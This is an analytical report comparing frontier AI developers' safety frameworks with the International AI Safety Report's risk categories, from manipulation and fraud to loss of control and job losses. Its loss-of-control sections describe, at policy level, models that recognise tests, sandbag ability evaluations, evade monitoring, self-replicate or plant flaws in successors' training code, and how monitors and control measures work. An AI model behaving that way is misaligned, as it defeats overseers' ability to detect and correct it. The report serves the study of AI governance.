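Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the concern that someone could misuse a model with powerful manipulative abilities to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially. The change must occur in "identified high stakes contexts" over the course of interactions with the model, and be likely to lead to severe harm. When Axios asked how the company was limiting the danger, a Google DeepMind representative said it had developed new tests, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

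This definition covers only part of the Report's "influence and manipulation". A chatbot that gradually talks voters out of their views might qualify. But if a propagandist had a model write thousands of posts, their readers would never interact with the model. The Report includes that kind of use, and says that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing in experiments.

Google DeepMind still calls its manipulation level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, but applies the same procedure to it as to the weapons and cyber levels. If a model reaches the level, the company has to prepare safeguards and a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can't release the model externally until an internal governance body has judged that risk acceptable.

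NVIDIA and G42 promise less. NVIDIA lists persuasion and manipulation among its potential frontier risks but sets no threshold. Manipulation appears in G42's row of the Report's table, but according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, G42's initial list of capabilities to monitor contains only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Neither company has revised its framework since February 2025.

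OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction from Google DeepMind. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of its main categories. Under that framework, OpenAI would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025), so a model could in principle have been too persuasive to release. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse of its products. Fortune found experts divided over the revision as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories and others voicing concern.

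In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best addressed by measures like monitoring after release, not by testing the model beforehand. It also says its approach to assessing manipulation risk is still at an early stage.

This argument has some merit. How much harm an influence campaign does depends on who runs it, how many accounts they control and whether anyone believes them. A test before release can't measure much of that, while monitoring may reveal a campaign as it develops. But monitoring starts only after release, doesn't require the company to decide in advance how persuasive is too persuasive, and won't help much if people can download the weights and run the model themselves. Google DeepMind's tests with human participants suggest that a developer can measure at least part of a model's ability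 to persuade before release, so OpenAI's argument supports adding monitoring more than it supports dropping the threshold.

European rules have since brought manipulation back into OpenAI's documents. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. They must also define measurable tiers for each risk they identify, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's compliance framework has tiers for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but only a paragraph on manipulation, which calls the approach exploratory. The public text is a summary for the purposes of the code, so the full version may contain more.

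Google DeepMind's main framework includes a threshold for manipulation. Anthropic's main policy has no such threshold. Its compliance framework didn't list manipulation among its risks when Anthropic announced it in December 2025, but Anthropic added tiers for it in March 2026. OpenAI names manipulation as a risk but has no public tiers for it.

### Fraud, blackmail and sexual content

Cohere's framework is the only one of the twelve that lists any of the criminal content named in the Report. Its examples of malicious use are malware and child sexual exploitation. METR attributes this to Cohere's approach, which, like NVIDIA's, emphasises risks in particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophe. However, Cohere sets no capability threshold for child sexual exploitation, so it does not track that risk. None of the twelve companies lists fraud, blackmail of one person by another,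 or non-consensual images of adults as a risk domain.

OpenAI's compliance framework covers extortion only under loss of control, which includes a model acting autonomously in a way that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The framework would therefore cover a model that extorted money without being told to. It has no category for a criminal using the same model to write blackmail threats, even though the harm to the victim could be identical.

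Most companies rely on usage policies, which bind their customers, to address these crimes. A framework binds the company itself. Under its compliance framework, for example, OpenAI won't deploy a model unless the risk remaining after safeguards is at an acceptable level.

Usage policies and safety frameworks differ most in timing. Suppose a company finds, a week before launch, that its new model is far better than the old one at impersonating people's relatives. The usage policy already forbids using the model for scams, so it doesn't need to change and the launch can go ahead. If the company's safety framework had a threshold for fraud, the same finding could require the company to add safeguards before launch.

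In practice, safety frameworks and usage policies overlap because a company can use the same tools for both. A filter that detects requests for weapons can work alongside one that detects scams, and Anthropic's recommendations for meeting its bioweapons threshold include quickly finding and acting on violations of its Usage Policy. Reaching a threshold also doesn't necessarily delay a release. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may take into account that a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. But the company still has to make that decision before release, which a usage policy doesn't require.

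Usage policies have an advantage for common crimes because they can cover every model a company offers, including old and cheap ones, and a scammer seldom needs the newest. A capability threshold would also be hard to set, since writing a convincing scam email takes little more skill than writing an honest one. Bengio and colleagues add that these harms are well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited, which would make it difficult to know how much harm a new model had added. These points explain why a company might not want to treat fraud exactly like bioweapons, but they don't prevent it from promising to measure how much a new model helps scammers and to respond if the increase were large.

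### A bioweapon and a scam in Anthropic's documents

Anthropic's documents treat two misuse risks very differently. In one, a user with a biology degree might want Claude's help to make a known pathogen, and in the other, a user might want it to write messages for a fake investment scheme.

Anthropic had a threshold for the first user's request well before Claude could meet it. The threshold applied to models able to significantly help people with a basic science background to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the threshold, or if the company had put the stronger ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that Anthropic had also committed from the start to pause development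 and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic had begun planning the safeguards by October 2024. It described four layers: controls on who gets access, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring that looks for harmful use afterwards, and a procedure for finding and fixing jailbreaks, which are ways around the safeguards. In 2025 it decided to apply the safeguards to its next top model whether or not testing had shown that the model needed them. Anthropic said it wanted to be ready before the safeguards were required and expected to need practice to improve them. It released Claude Opus 4 with them in May.

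The first user would still face these protections today. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to keep them at least as strong as before, with filters, access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security for the model's weights. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the danger remaining after safeguards. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide how it affects deployment.

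But the promise to hold back a release is weaker than it was. Anthropic now explicitly commits to a delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, though it says it may also pause in other cases. If a model crossed the upper threshold, for new weapons, the company itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as the present ones to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on early detection. It recommends that the industry as a whole do more, including adopting security that would probably have to stop even well-resourced thieves, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard alone.

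Much less in the frameworks applies to the second user. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for fraud and no safeguards that depend on one. It leaves such harms to the Usage Policy. The Risk Reports must cover at least the dangers in the policy's table, which doesn't include fraud. The compliance framework has no fraud category either, although a scam that involved breaking into computers might come under cyber offence.

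Claude may well refuse to write scam messages, and Anthropic can test new models for their usefulness to scammers and publish the results. But Anthropic's framework has no threshold, required report or promised safeguard for scams. If the next version of Claude were twice as useful for scamming people out of their savings, Anthropic would have to decide on its own what to do, and it could release the model on schedule without violating the framework.

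## Malfunctions in the frameworks: reliability and loss of control

None of the twelve frameworks covers both kinds of malfunction in the Report. Nine address loss of control in some form but have no entry for everyday errors or for bias, which the Report's January 2025 edition also counted as a malfunction. Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks list everyday harms but not loss of control, and Meta's 2025 framework includes neither.

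| Developer | Reliability | Bias (2025 edition only) | Loss of control | What the loss-of-control entry examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Absent | Absent | Tracked | Automated AI research |
| Anthropic | Absent | Absent | Tracked | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Cohere | Named | Named | Absent | |
| G42 | Absent | Absent | Named | Autonomous operation |
| Google DeepMind | Absent | Absent | Tracked | Stealth and situational awareness; automated AI research |
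| Magic | Absent | Absent | Tracked | Automated AI research; autonomous replication |
| Meta | Absent | Absent | Absent | |
| Microsoft | Absent | Absent | Tracked | Advanced autonomy, including AI research |
| Naver | Absent | Absent | Named | Loss of control in general |
| NVIDIA | Absent | Named | Absent | |
| OpenAI | Absent | Absent | Tracked | AI self-improvement |
| xAI | Absent | Absent | Tracked | Rate of dishonest answers |

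As in the table on malicious use, the rows for Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI describe their 2025 texts. The table doesn't use "elsewhere" for reliability and bias, because most of the companies publish some test results on both outside their frameworks. G42's entry counts as "named" because its initial monitoring list doesn't include autonomous operation.

### Everyday errors and bias

The reliability failures described in the Report, from false statements to botched agent tasks, persist even in very capable systems. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of general-purpose AI "jagged". Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still had trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from a basic error in a long task.

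Capability thresholds are a poor fit for this kind of failure. When a company tests for a threshold, it tries to get the model's best performance, because a single success at designing a pathogen could do great harm. Reliability depends instead on how often a model fails in ordinary use, and a model can keep failing at simple tasks even as its best work improves. To track reliability, a company would need a different limit, such as a maximum error rate for a given task.

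Cohere comes closest to covering these failures. It divides risks into malicious use and harm from non-malicious use, and gives insecure code and illegal discrimination as examples of the second. For instance, a shop owner might ask for a payment page and get code with a security hole. Because Cohere grades risks by likelihood as well as severity, a frequent, moderate harm can rank alongside a rare, severe one. But it doesn't say what rate of insecure code would lead it to withhold a model.

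NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale as a risk. "At scale" probably excludes one biased answer about one job applicant, but it would cover a model that sorts applicants for hundreds of employers. As with its other risks, NVIDIA sets no level of discrimination that triggers a particular response, because it scores the model as a whole.

No other framework sets a threshold for reliability. xAI's December 2025 framework came closest by setting a maximum score on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise gives as true. Zhu quotes the limit as a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2", which is lenient, since a model could give dishonest answers in 49% of the test cases and pass. MASK checks consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that is consistently wrong about a drug dose would do well. xAI used the score as a measure for loss of control,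 and in June 2026 replaced the numerical limit with general criteria for acceptable risk.

### Test results that trigger nothing

Companies mostly report errors and bias in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe how they tested it and what they found. A system card may give the share of factual questions a model answered incorrectly, or its scores on a test for social stereotypes. Zhu left system cards out of the collection of frameworks because they describe a model at one point in time. Frameworks instead contain promises about future models.

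Anthropic publishes system cards and the Risk Reports that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires. It says it aims to hold the Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than the system cards. The Risk Reports must also explain why the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the catastrophic risks. The policy does not require the same explanation for false answers or faulty code.

As with fraud, a bad test result does not have to delay a launch. If a new model invented legal citations twice as often as the old one, the company could report the figure in the system card, or leave the test out of the next system card, without breaking a promise in its framework.

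Publishing the figure still has some effect, because customers can compare models and switch. A software firm that keeps finding bugs in a model's code has good reason to move to a competitor, and the developer knows this. That pressure is much stronger for reliability than for bioweapons, whose victims are mostly not customers. This is a fair argument for keeping ordinary errors out of a framework about catastrophe. The pressure is weaker when users can't spot the error, as with a plausible but false answer to a medical question. It hardly helps a job applicant rejected by a biased model, because the employer chose the model and the applicant may never learn of it.

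Some reliability failures could also be severe, and the frameworks' loss-of-control entries don't clearly cover them. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that could carry out sabotage if directed toward that goal, "either deliberately or inadvertently". "Inadvertently" seems to refer to training that gives a model a harmful goal by accident. On the most natural reading, the threshold would not cover an agent that has no such goal but misreads an instruction and wipes a hospital's records.

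### Misalignment as a risk of its own

If an agent ignores an order but an engineer can still switch it off, this isn't loss of control as the Report defines it, because people have a clear way to regain control. To meet the definition, a system would have to be able to get around oversight, behave in a way that used this ability, and have an opportunity to do so, such as access to the computers it runs on. The frameworks differ mostly in which of these conditions they examine.

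Google DeepMind has come closest to addressing loss of control directly. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, it looked for a basic level of instrumental reasoning (the ability to work out intermediate steps towards a goal) at which a model might undermine human control. It described its instrumental reasoning levels as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

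Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, includes a level for "stealth and situational awareness". It defines situational awareness as a model's ability to find and use relevant details of the setting it runs in, and stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when the company can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. The company then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk uses inside Google. If it finds that risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces on the way to an answer.

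This level is still weaker than the levels for weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind calls it a Tracked Capability Level, its term for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm, and doesn't require the safety case that it requires at a critical level. The company can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities, or behavioural tendencies, needed to cause material harm. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tier overall but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. That objection is particularly strong here because outsiders can't check a judgment about a model's tendencies without access to the model and the test records.

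Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on both how people use a system and what it can do. People must rely heavily on the system, and it must have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. It must also plausibly be able to commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that AI companies use themselves, because such a system could influence its successors' training and the evidence people see about their safety.

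Once a system crosses the threshold, Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will describe the system's abilities and tendencies, the company's monitoring and the overall level of risk. According to GovAI's summary of version 3.0, this is all Anthropic commits to at that threshold regardless of what its competitors do. The recommendation for the whole industry is stricter and calls for a strong argument that the systems won't carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard too but doesn't guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The threshold therefore counts as tracked, though Anthropic guarantees only that it will publish the reports.

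Naver and xAI have both loosened their approach. Under its 2024 framework, Naver aimed to evaluate its systems for loss of control every three months, and sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Version 2.0, from July 2026, replaces that schedule with an assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards, with separate criteria for context, use and impact. This could catch a small model in a dangerous role that a rule based on performance would have missed, but outsiders now have no date by which to expect a test. xAI's new criteria include no number to compare with a test result.

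### Automated research and replication

OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Magic address loss of control through abilities that could lead to it, especially automated AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states that the company tracks self-improvement partly because it could create new challenges for human control. If AI systems do most of the research, models may improve faster than people can test them. The same systems may also write the training code and analyse the safety tests for the next generation, so a hidden flaw in one model could affect both the next model and the evidence about its safety.

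Autonomous replication is a more direct route to loss of control, because a system that can copy itself to other computers would be hard to switch off. Magic's framework has an entry for it. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also made it a threshold that triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation, reasoning that replication at the level it had first considered didn't call for its ASL-3 safeguards. The current version of Anthropic's policy has no row for replication.

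Companies' thresholds for automated research differ in how much has to happen before the company must act. Google DeepMind's lower threshold is met when a model has been used to accelerate AI development and progress is substantially faster than historical rates. Its upper threshold is met when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that tries to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

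The lower threshold used to be more precise and easier to apply early. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up progress and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 removed both the number and the word "can". On its face, a model now reaches the threshold only after it has accelerated the company's research, so the safeguards might arrive after some of the acceleration they should contain. Google DeepMind can still act earlier because it sets alert thresholds slightly ahead of its critical levels, but the framework doesn't give a figure for the alert thresholds either.

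### Abilities and tendencies

Ability tests measure whether a model can do something when testers give it as much help as possible, while tendency tests measure whether it does so unprompted in realistic conditions. A model is likely to cause trouble without a malicious user only if it has both the ability and the tendency. For example, one model might be able to hide a flaw in a program but never do it, while another might often try to disable its monitoring but lack the skill to succeed.

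While models are weak, it is more useful to track their abilities than their tendencies, because tendencies hardly matter if a model can't carry out sabotage unnoticed. Anthropic accepts this reasoning, and writes that the safety argument for misaligned systems may at first be simple and rely heavily on what the systems can't do.

The argument stops working once a model has the ability. The company then has to show that the model won't use that ability or that safeguards would stop it, and both are harder to establish. The International AI Safety Report says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well only when the situation looks like a test would score misleadingly well on tests of its tendencies. A model might also deliberately do badly on ability tests, but testers can partly counter this by training it further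 or giving it better tools.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes three sources of evidence about models' tendencies: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. It discusses what each can miss and includes a separate section on models' awareness of being tested. Using several methods is sensible because they fail in different ways. For instance, monitoring real work can reveal conduct that a model doesn't show on tests. But monitoring finds misbehaviour only after it has begun, so unlike an ability threshold, it can't support a promise to act beforehand.

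The two approaches also call for different safeguards. Companies address misuse by filtering users' requests and protecting the model's weights from theft. To address the model's own conduct, they have to restrict what it can reach, log what it does and have someone review the code it writes. Google DeepMind notes that strong security around the weights would help against a model that tried to copy itself out, but this security would not stop a model from inserting a flaw into its successor's training code while doing its assigned job.

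The distinction matters in practice because a framework can track an ability that could lead to loss of control yet leave the protection against the model itself unclear. OpenAI's 2025 framework is an example. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model with High ability in cybersecurity "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The "probably" is the commentary's own, so even a close reader of the framework was unsure when those safeguards applied.

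### The repeated redrafting of Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated research more often than any other part of its policy on loss of control. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower level, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper level covered those that could dramatically speed up the scaling of AI systems.

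If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that identified the most immediate misalignment risks and explained how the company had mitigated them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

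Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the old scheme. The policy now has no separate level for entry-level research, although Anthropic writes that earlier thresholds with lighter safeguards may be sensible. The separate threshold for misaligned AI partly fills the gap, because it can apply well before a model replaces any researchers. The guaranteed consequence is now a description in a Risk Report instead of an affirmative case about misalignment.

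Version 3.0 also measured acceleration by whether AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This could mean either that AI had doubled the rate of progress or that it had doubled researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress. A footnote in the current text illustrates the difference in size. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 81-fold.

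Version 3.4, from July 2026, gives two ways to cross the threshold:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three model generations. It must be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

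The July revision addresses a harder case, in which AI tools make research far faster but progress elsewhere slows down, for example because computing power grows less quickly, so the overall rate stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold. It argues that the two effects might keep offsetting each other, so there would be no strong reason to expect the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant to identify.

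That is reasonable for a threshold about speed, but less so for one about control. AI systems that did nearly all of a company's research would have the same opportunities for sabotage whether progress was steady or rapid. Faster progress would leave people less time to notice, but even at a steady pace they would lack the understanding they had lost by handing over the work. Anthropic's first route would cover full replacement of its researchers, and its misalignment threshold would cover heavy reliance short of that. Between those two levels, a company could depend on AI for most of its research and have to provide only the published description.

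Narrower wording of the threshold postpones more than the safeguards for automated research, because Anthropic also uses the threshold to define a "highly capable" model. If a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version leaves out important information, every part of the report must go to at least one outside reviewer, though not necessarily the same one. Anthropic's explicit promises to delay development in certain competitive situations also apply only to highly capable models.

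Anthropic's compliance framework has changed in the same way. Its "Sabotage and Loss of Control" category has a second tier that covers automated research. According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, Anthropic revised its tiers in all four risk categories on 2 March 2026, then rewrote the automated-research tier on 8 June to better reflect the underlying danger and again on 24 July to match version 3.4 of the main policy. Zhu could not retrieve the three earlier texts, which Anthropic had withdrawn, so readers have the company's description of each change but can't compare the wording.

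Anthropic has kept redrafting the threshold while its own models were approaching it. This isn't clear evidence of bad faith, since Anthropic admits that the threshold has proved difficult to put into practice, and version 3.4 is more exact than a phrase like "dramatic acceleration" alone. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff reported a mean fourfold gain in productivity from the company's Mythos Preview model. Under the current wording, that figure doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because a gain in productivity need not produce an equal gain in progress.

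### Models that stay inside the company

A model can contribute to loss of control before any customer uses it. Charnock and colleagues point out that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research inside a company could manipulate safety research, put exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of later models. A framework that applied only at public release would not cover these risks.

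The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI now cover some internal use, each in a different way. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches the stealth level or an automated-research level needs the same internal approval before a high-risk internal deployment as before a public release. The company's examples of such deployments are using the model to build internal security infrastructure and to automate AI research.

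However, further development doesn't need the same approval, and the levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation require deployment safeguards only for external use. Google DeepMind also schedules its main capability assessment for a new model before the first external deployment. It says it manages risk throughout development, but its framework sets no equivalent deadline for assessing a model that its researchers start using months before the public does.

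Anthropic relies more on disclosure. Its Risk Reports must cover any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that such a model goes significantly beyond every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, though the model may already be in use during that time. In later Risk Reports, Anthropic must also review whether its decisions to use models internally between reports still appear reasonable.

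These rules give outsiders information they would otherwise lack, but much depends on what Anthropic concludes about its own models. The rules apply when the company determines that a model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed in public. A series of smaller increases in risk might not lead to that conclusion, although they would add up over time unless Anthropic published an analysis along the way.

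OpenAI has gone further in practice than its framework requires. The 2025 text requires safeguards during development only for a model at the Critical level. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the early evidence about Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

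OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The new rules cover all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. Detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

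OpenAI has said it will add these measures to its Preparedness Framework. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said a framework for this was in preparation. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was treating research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with close monitoring of behaviour during internal deployment. But until the new framework appears, OpenAI can change most of these practices without revising the policy outsiders use to judge it.

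Outside rules only partly make up for this. Charnock and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries. The EU's code of practice asks companies to describe how they have used a model, including to develop or oversee other models. Neither specifies which facts companies must give. Charnock and colleagues propose some, such as how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

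Such details would help outsiders judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, and some evidence suggests that a company can't judge this alone. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

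## Systemic risks in the frameworks: jobs, human autonomy and the environment

None of the twelve frameworks tracks or names any of the Report's systemic risks. The February 2026 edition has two, labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy. Five others appear only in the January 2025 edition: the environment, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the global divide in AI research. Some frameworks have entries or phrases that come close to one of these risks. The table gives the closest ones, but none of them covers the risk at the head of its column.

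| Developer | Closest to the labour market | Closest to human autonomy | Closest to the five older risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Automated AI research | None | None |
| Anthropic | AI that could replace its own researchers | Heavy reliance on AI as an opening for sabotage | Energy as a research field; privacy as a reason for redactions |
| Cohere | None | None | None |
| G42 | None | Manipulation | None |
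| Google DeepMind | Automated AI research | Harmful manipulation | None |
| Magic | Automated AI research | None | None |
| Meta | None | None | None |
| Microsoft | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | None | None |
| Naver | None | None | None |
| NVIDIA | None | Persuasion and manipulation | None |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | Persuasion, which the text excludes | None |
| xAI | None | None | None |

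The rows for Anthropic and OpenAI describe the current texts of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the *Preparedness Framework*. The other ten rows follow the list of covered risks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), except for G42's manipulation entry, which comes from the Report's table. Five of those ten companies have since revised their frameworks, so the table could omit a recent addition.

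### What a word search finds

The words "jobs", "unemployment", "wages", "workforce" and "copyright" do not appear in Anthropic's policy, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, or in the main text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. "Employees" appears in all three, but always means the company's own staff.

Other words from the Report's list do appear in the frameworks, usually with a different meaning. "Autonomy" and "autonomous" describe only AI systems, not people. Anthropic's policy mentions energy only as a field, like robotics and weapons development, in which very fast research could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. The same policy uses "ecosystem" to mean the AI industry. OpenAI's compliance framework uses "environments" to mean computer systems.

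The texts contain two explicit exclusions. Anthropic makes a general one, limiting its policy to catastrophic risks and saying it doesn't want to expand the policy "to address every obligation we face". OpenAI excludes only persuasion, which it says doesn't meet its definition of severe harm. It also argues that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", which is close to the Report's use of "systemic". Neither company says that it considered job loss and rejected it.

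Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning. Unemployment severe enough to bring down governments would arguably fit this definition. Anthropic is not obliged to analyse that danger, but it could do so in its next Risk Report without amending the policy, because the policy's table lists only the minimum set of risks that a Risk Report must cover.

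The compliance documents don't fill the gap. The risks in Anthropic's plan for complying with California's law included cyberattacks, biological threats, nuclear risks and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic has since added manipulation. OpenAI (2026) says its compliance framework applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations, so there is no obvious way for it to cover a risk that is missing from both the laws and the Preparedness Framework.

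### Jobs

Job losses could be large enough to meet the companies' own thresholds for serious harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. If each worker who lost a job lost $50,000 a year, four million workers would lose $200 billion in a year. The compliance framework's threshold is much lower, at more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, and the combined losses of about 20,000 workers would reach it in a year.

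But OpenAI's definition gives $1 billion in damage from a single incident as an example of severe harm, and layoffs at thousands of employers are not one incident. The example doesn't strictly rule out other kinds of harm, but OpenAI doesn't say whether lost wages count as economic damage. Perhaps they shouldn't count in full, since employers and customers may gain part of what workers lose. The Preparedness Framework also tracks only harms that are immediate or can't feasibly be remedied, which probably excludes a slow fall in employment.

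Both companies do measure how well AI can replace their own research staff. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much, compared with 2024, as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether models could replace its research staff at a competitive cost. The companies use these thresholds to warn of faster AI progress, and neither threshold covers what happens to the workers.

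Companies publish a good deal about work outside their frameworks. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, uses conversations with Claude to estimate which work tasks people give it. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, compares the output of models with that of experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. Together, these data on what people already do with models and what models could do come fairly close to what a company would need to know before it made a promise about jobs, but neither company's framework uses them.

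OpenAI's public policy agenda also covers employment, under the heading of workforce and economic transition (OpenAI, 2026). The agenda places this heading under "AI resilience in a changing world", beside education and deepfakes, while its "Safety" part covers frontier models and young users. The Report makes a similar division when it refers readers to its section on societal resilience for systemic risks. OpenAI's agenda can influence what governments do for displaced workers, but it sets no level of job loss at which OpenAI would have to change its own plans.

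OpenAI's coming rewrite of the Preparedness Framework seems unlikely to change this. OpenAI said it would bring together safeguards for monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, but the announcement doesn't cover employment.

When Anthropic's Risk Reports weigh a model's benefits against its risks, they can count benefits of any kind but only catastrophic risks. A report could therefore include higher productivity as a benefit while leaving out the people who lost work because of the model.

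### What an if-then commitment on job loss would need

A company could write a promise about jobs in the same form as its promises about weapons. The example below is about customer-support agents, and its figures are illustrative.

| Part | Example | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Before release, the share of an agent's tasks that the model does as well as an experienced agent, and the cost; after release, employment of agents compared with similar occupations | Partly |
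| Threshold | 80% of tasks at no more than an agent's wage, or a 10% fall in employment within a year that AI plausibly explains | No |
| Response | Publish the estimate, give governments 90 days' notice before release, and report each quarter on how customers use the model for this work | Only for other risks |
| Responsible party | A named officer who approves the release and reports to the board | Yes, but with a narrower remit |

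The example has two measures because employment changes only after a release, while an if-then commitment should let a company act earlier. Tests like GDPval already supply much of the first measure. But they are limited because a model that can do most of the tasks in a job may still be unable to do the job. A support agent, for example, also has to calm an angry caller, notice a fraudulent refund request, and know when to ignore the script.

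Governments collect employment figures, but a company can't easily tell how much of a fall in employment its own model caused. Other companies' models, outsourcing or a weak economy could also explain the fall. Anthropic's threshold for automated research avoids a similar problem by requiring only that automation plausibly explains much of a speed-up in AI progress.

The same standard could work for jobs. It would produce some false alarms, which would matter a great deal if the response were to withhold a product, but not much if it were to publish an estimate.

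Only the threshold is wholly missing. Setting one would require a judgement about values as well as evidence. A 10% fall in employment in one occupation might be a disaster for a town with three call centres but barely visible in national statistics, and customers might welcome the cheaper service. Companies have already made hard judgements of this kind about weapons. Anthropic, for example, decided that its lower threshold should cover only weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.

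Filters would not help with job losses, because an employer who replaces support staff with Claude is using the product as intended. But the frameworks also include measures outside the model. If a model reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology, the company would halt further development and contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. At the High threshold for cybersecurity, it would contribute to better policies and tools for defence. Anthropic plans to give policymakers recommendations on detecting new weapons early. Warning a labour ministry that a model can do most of a support agent's work would be a similar measure.

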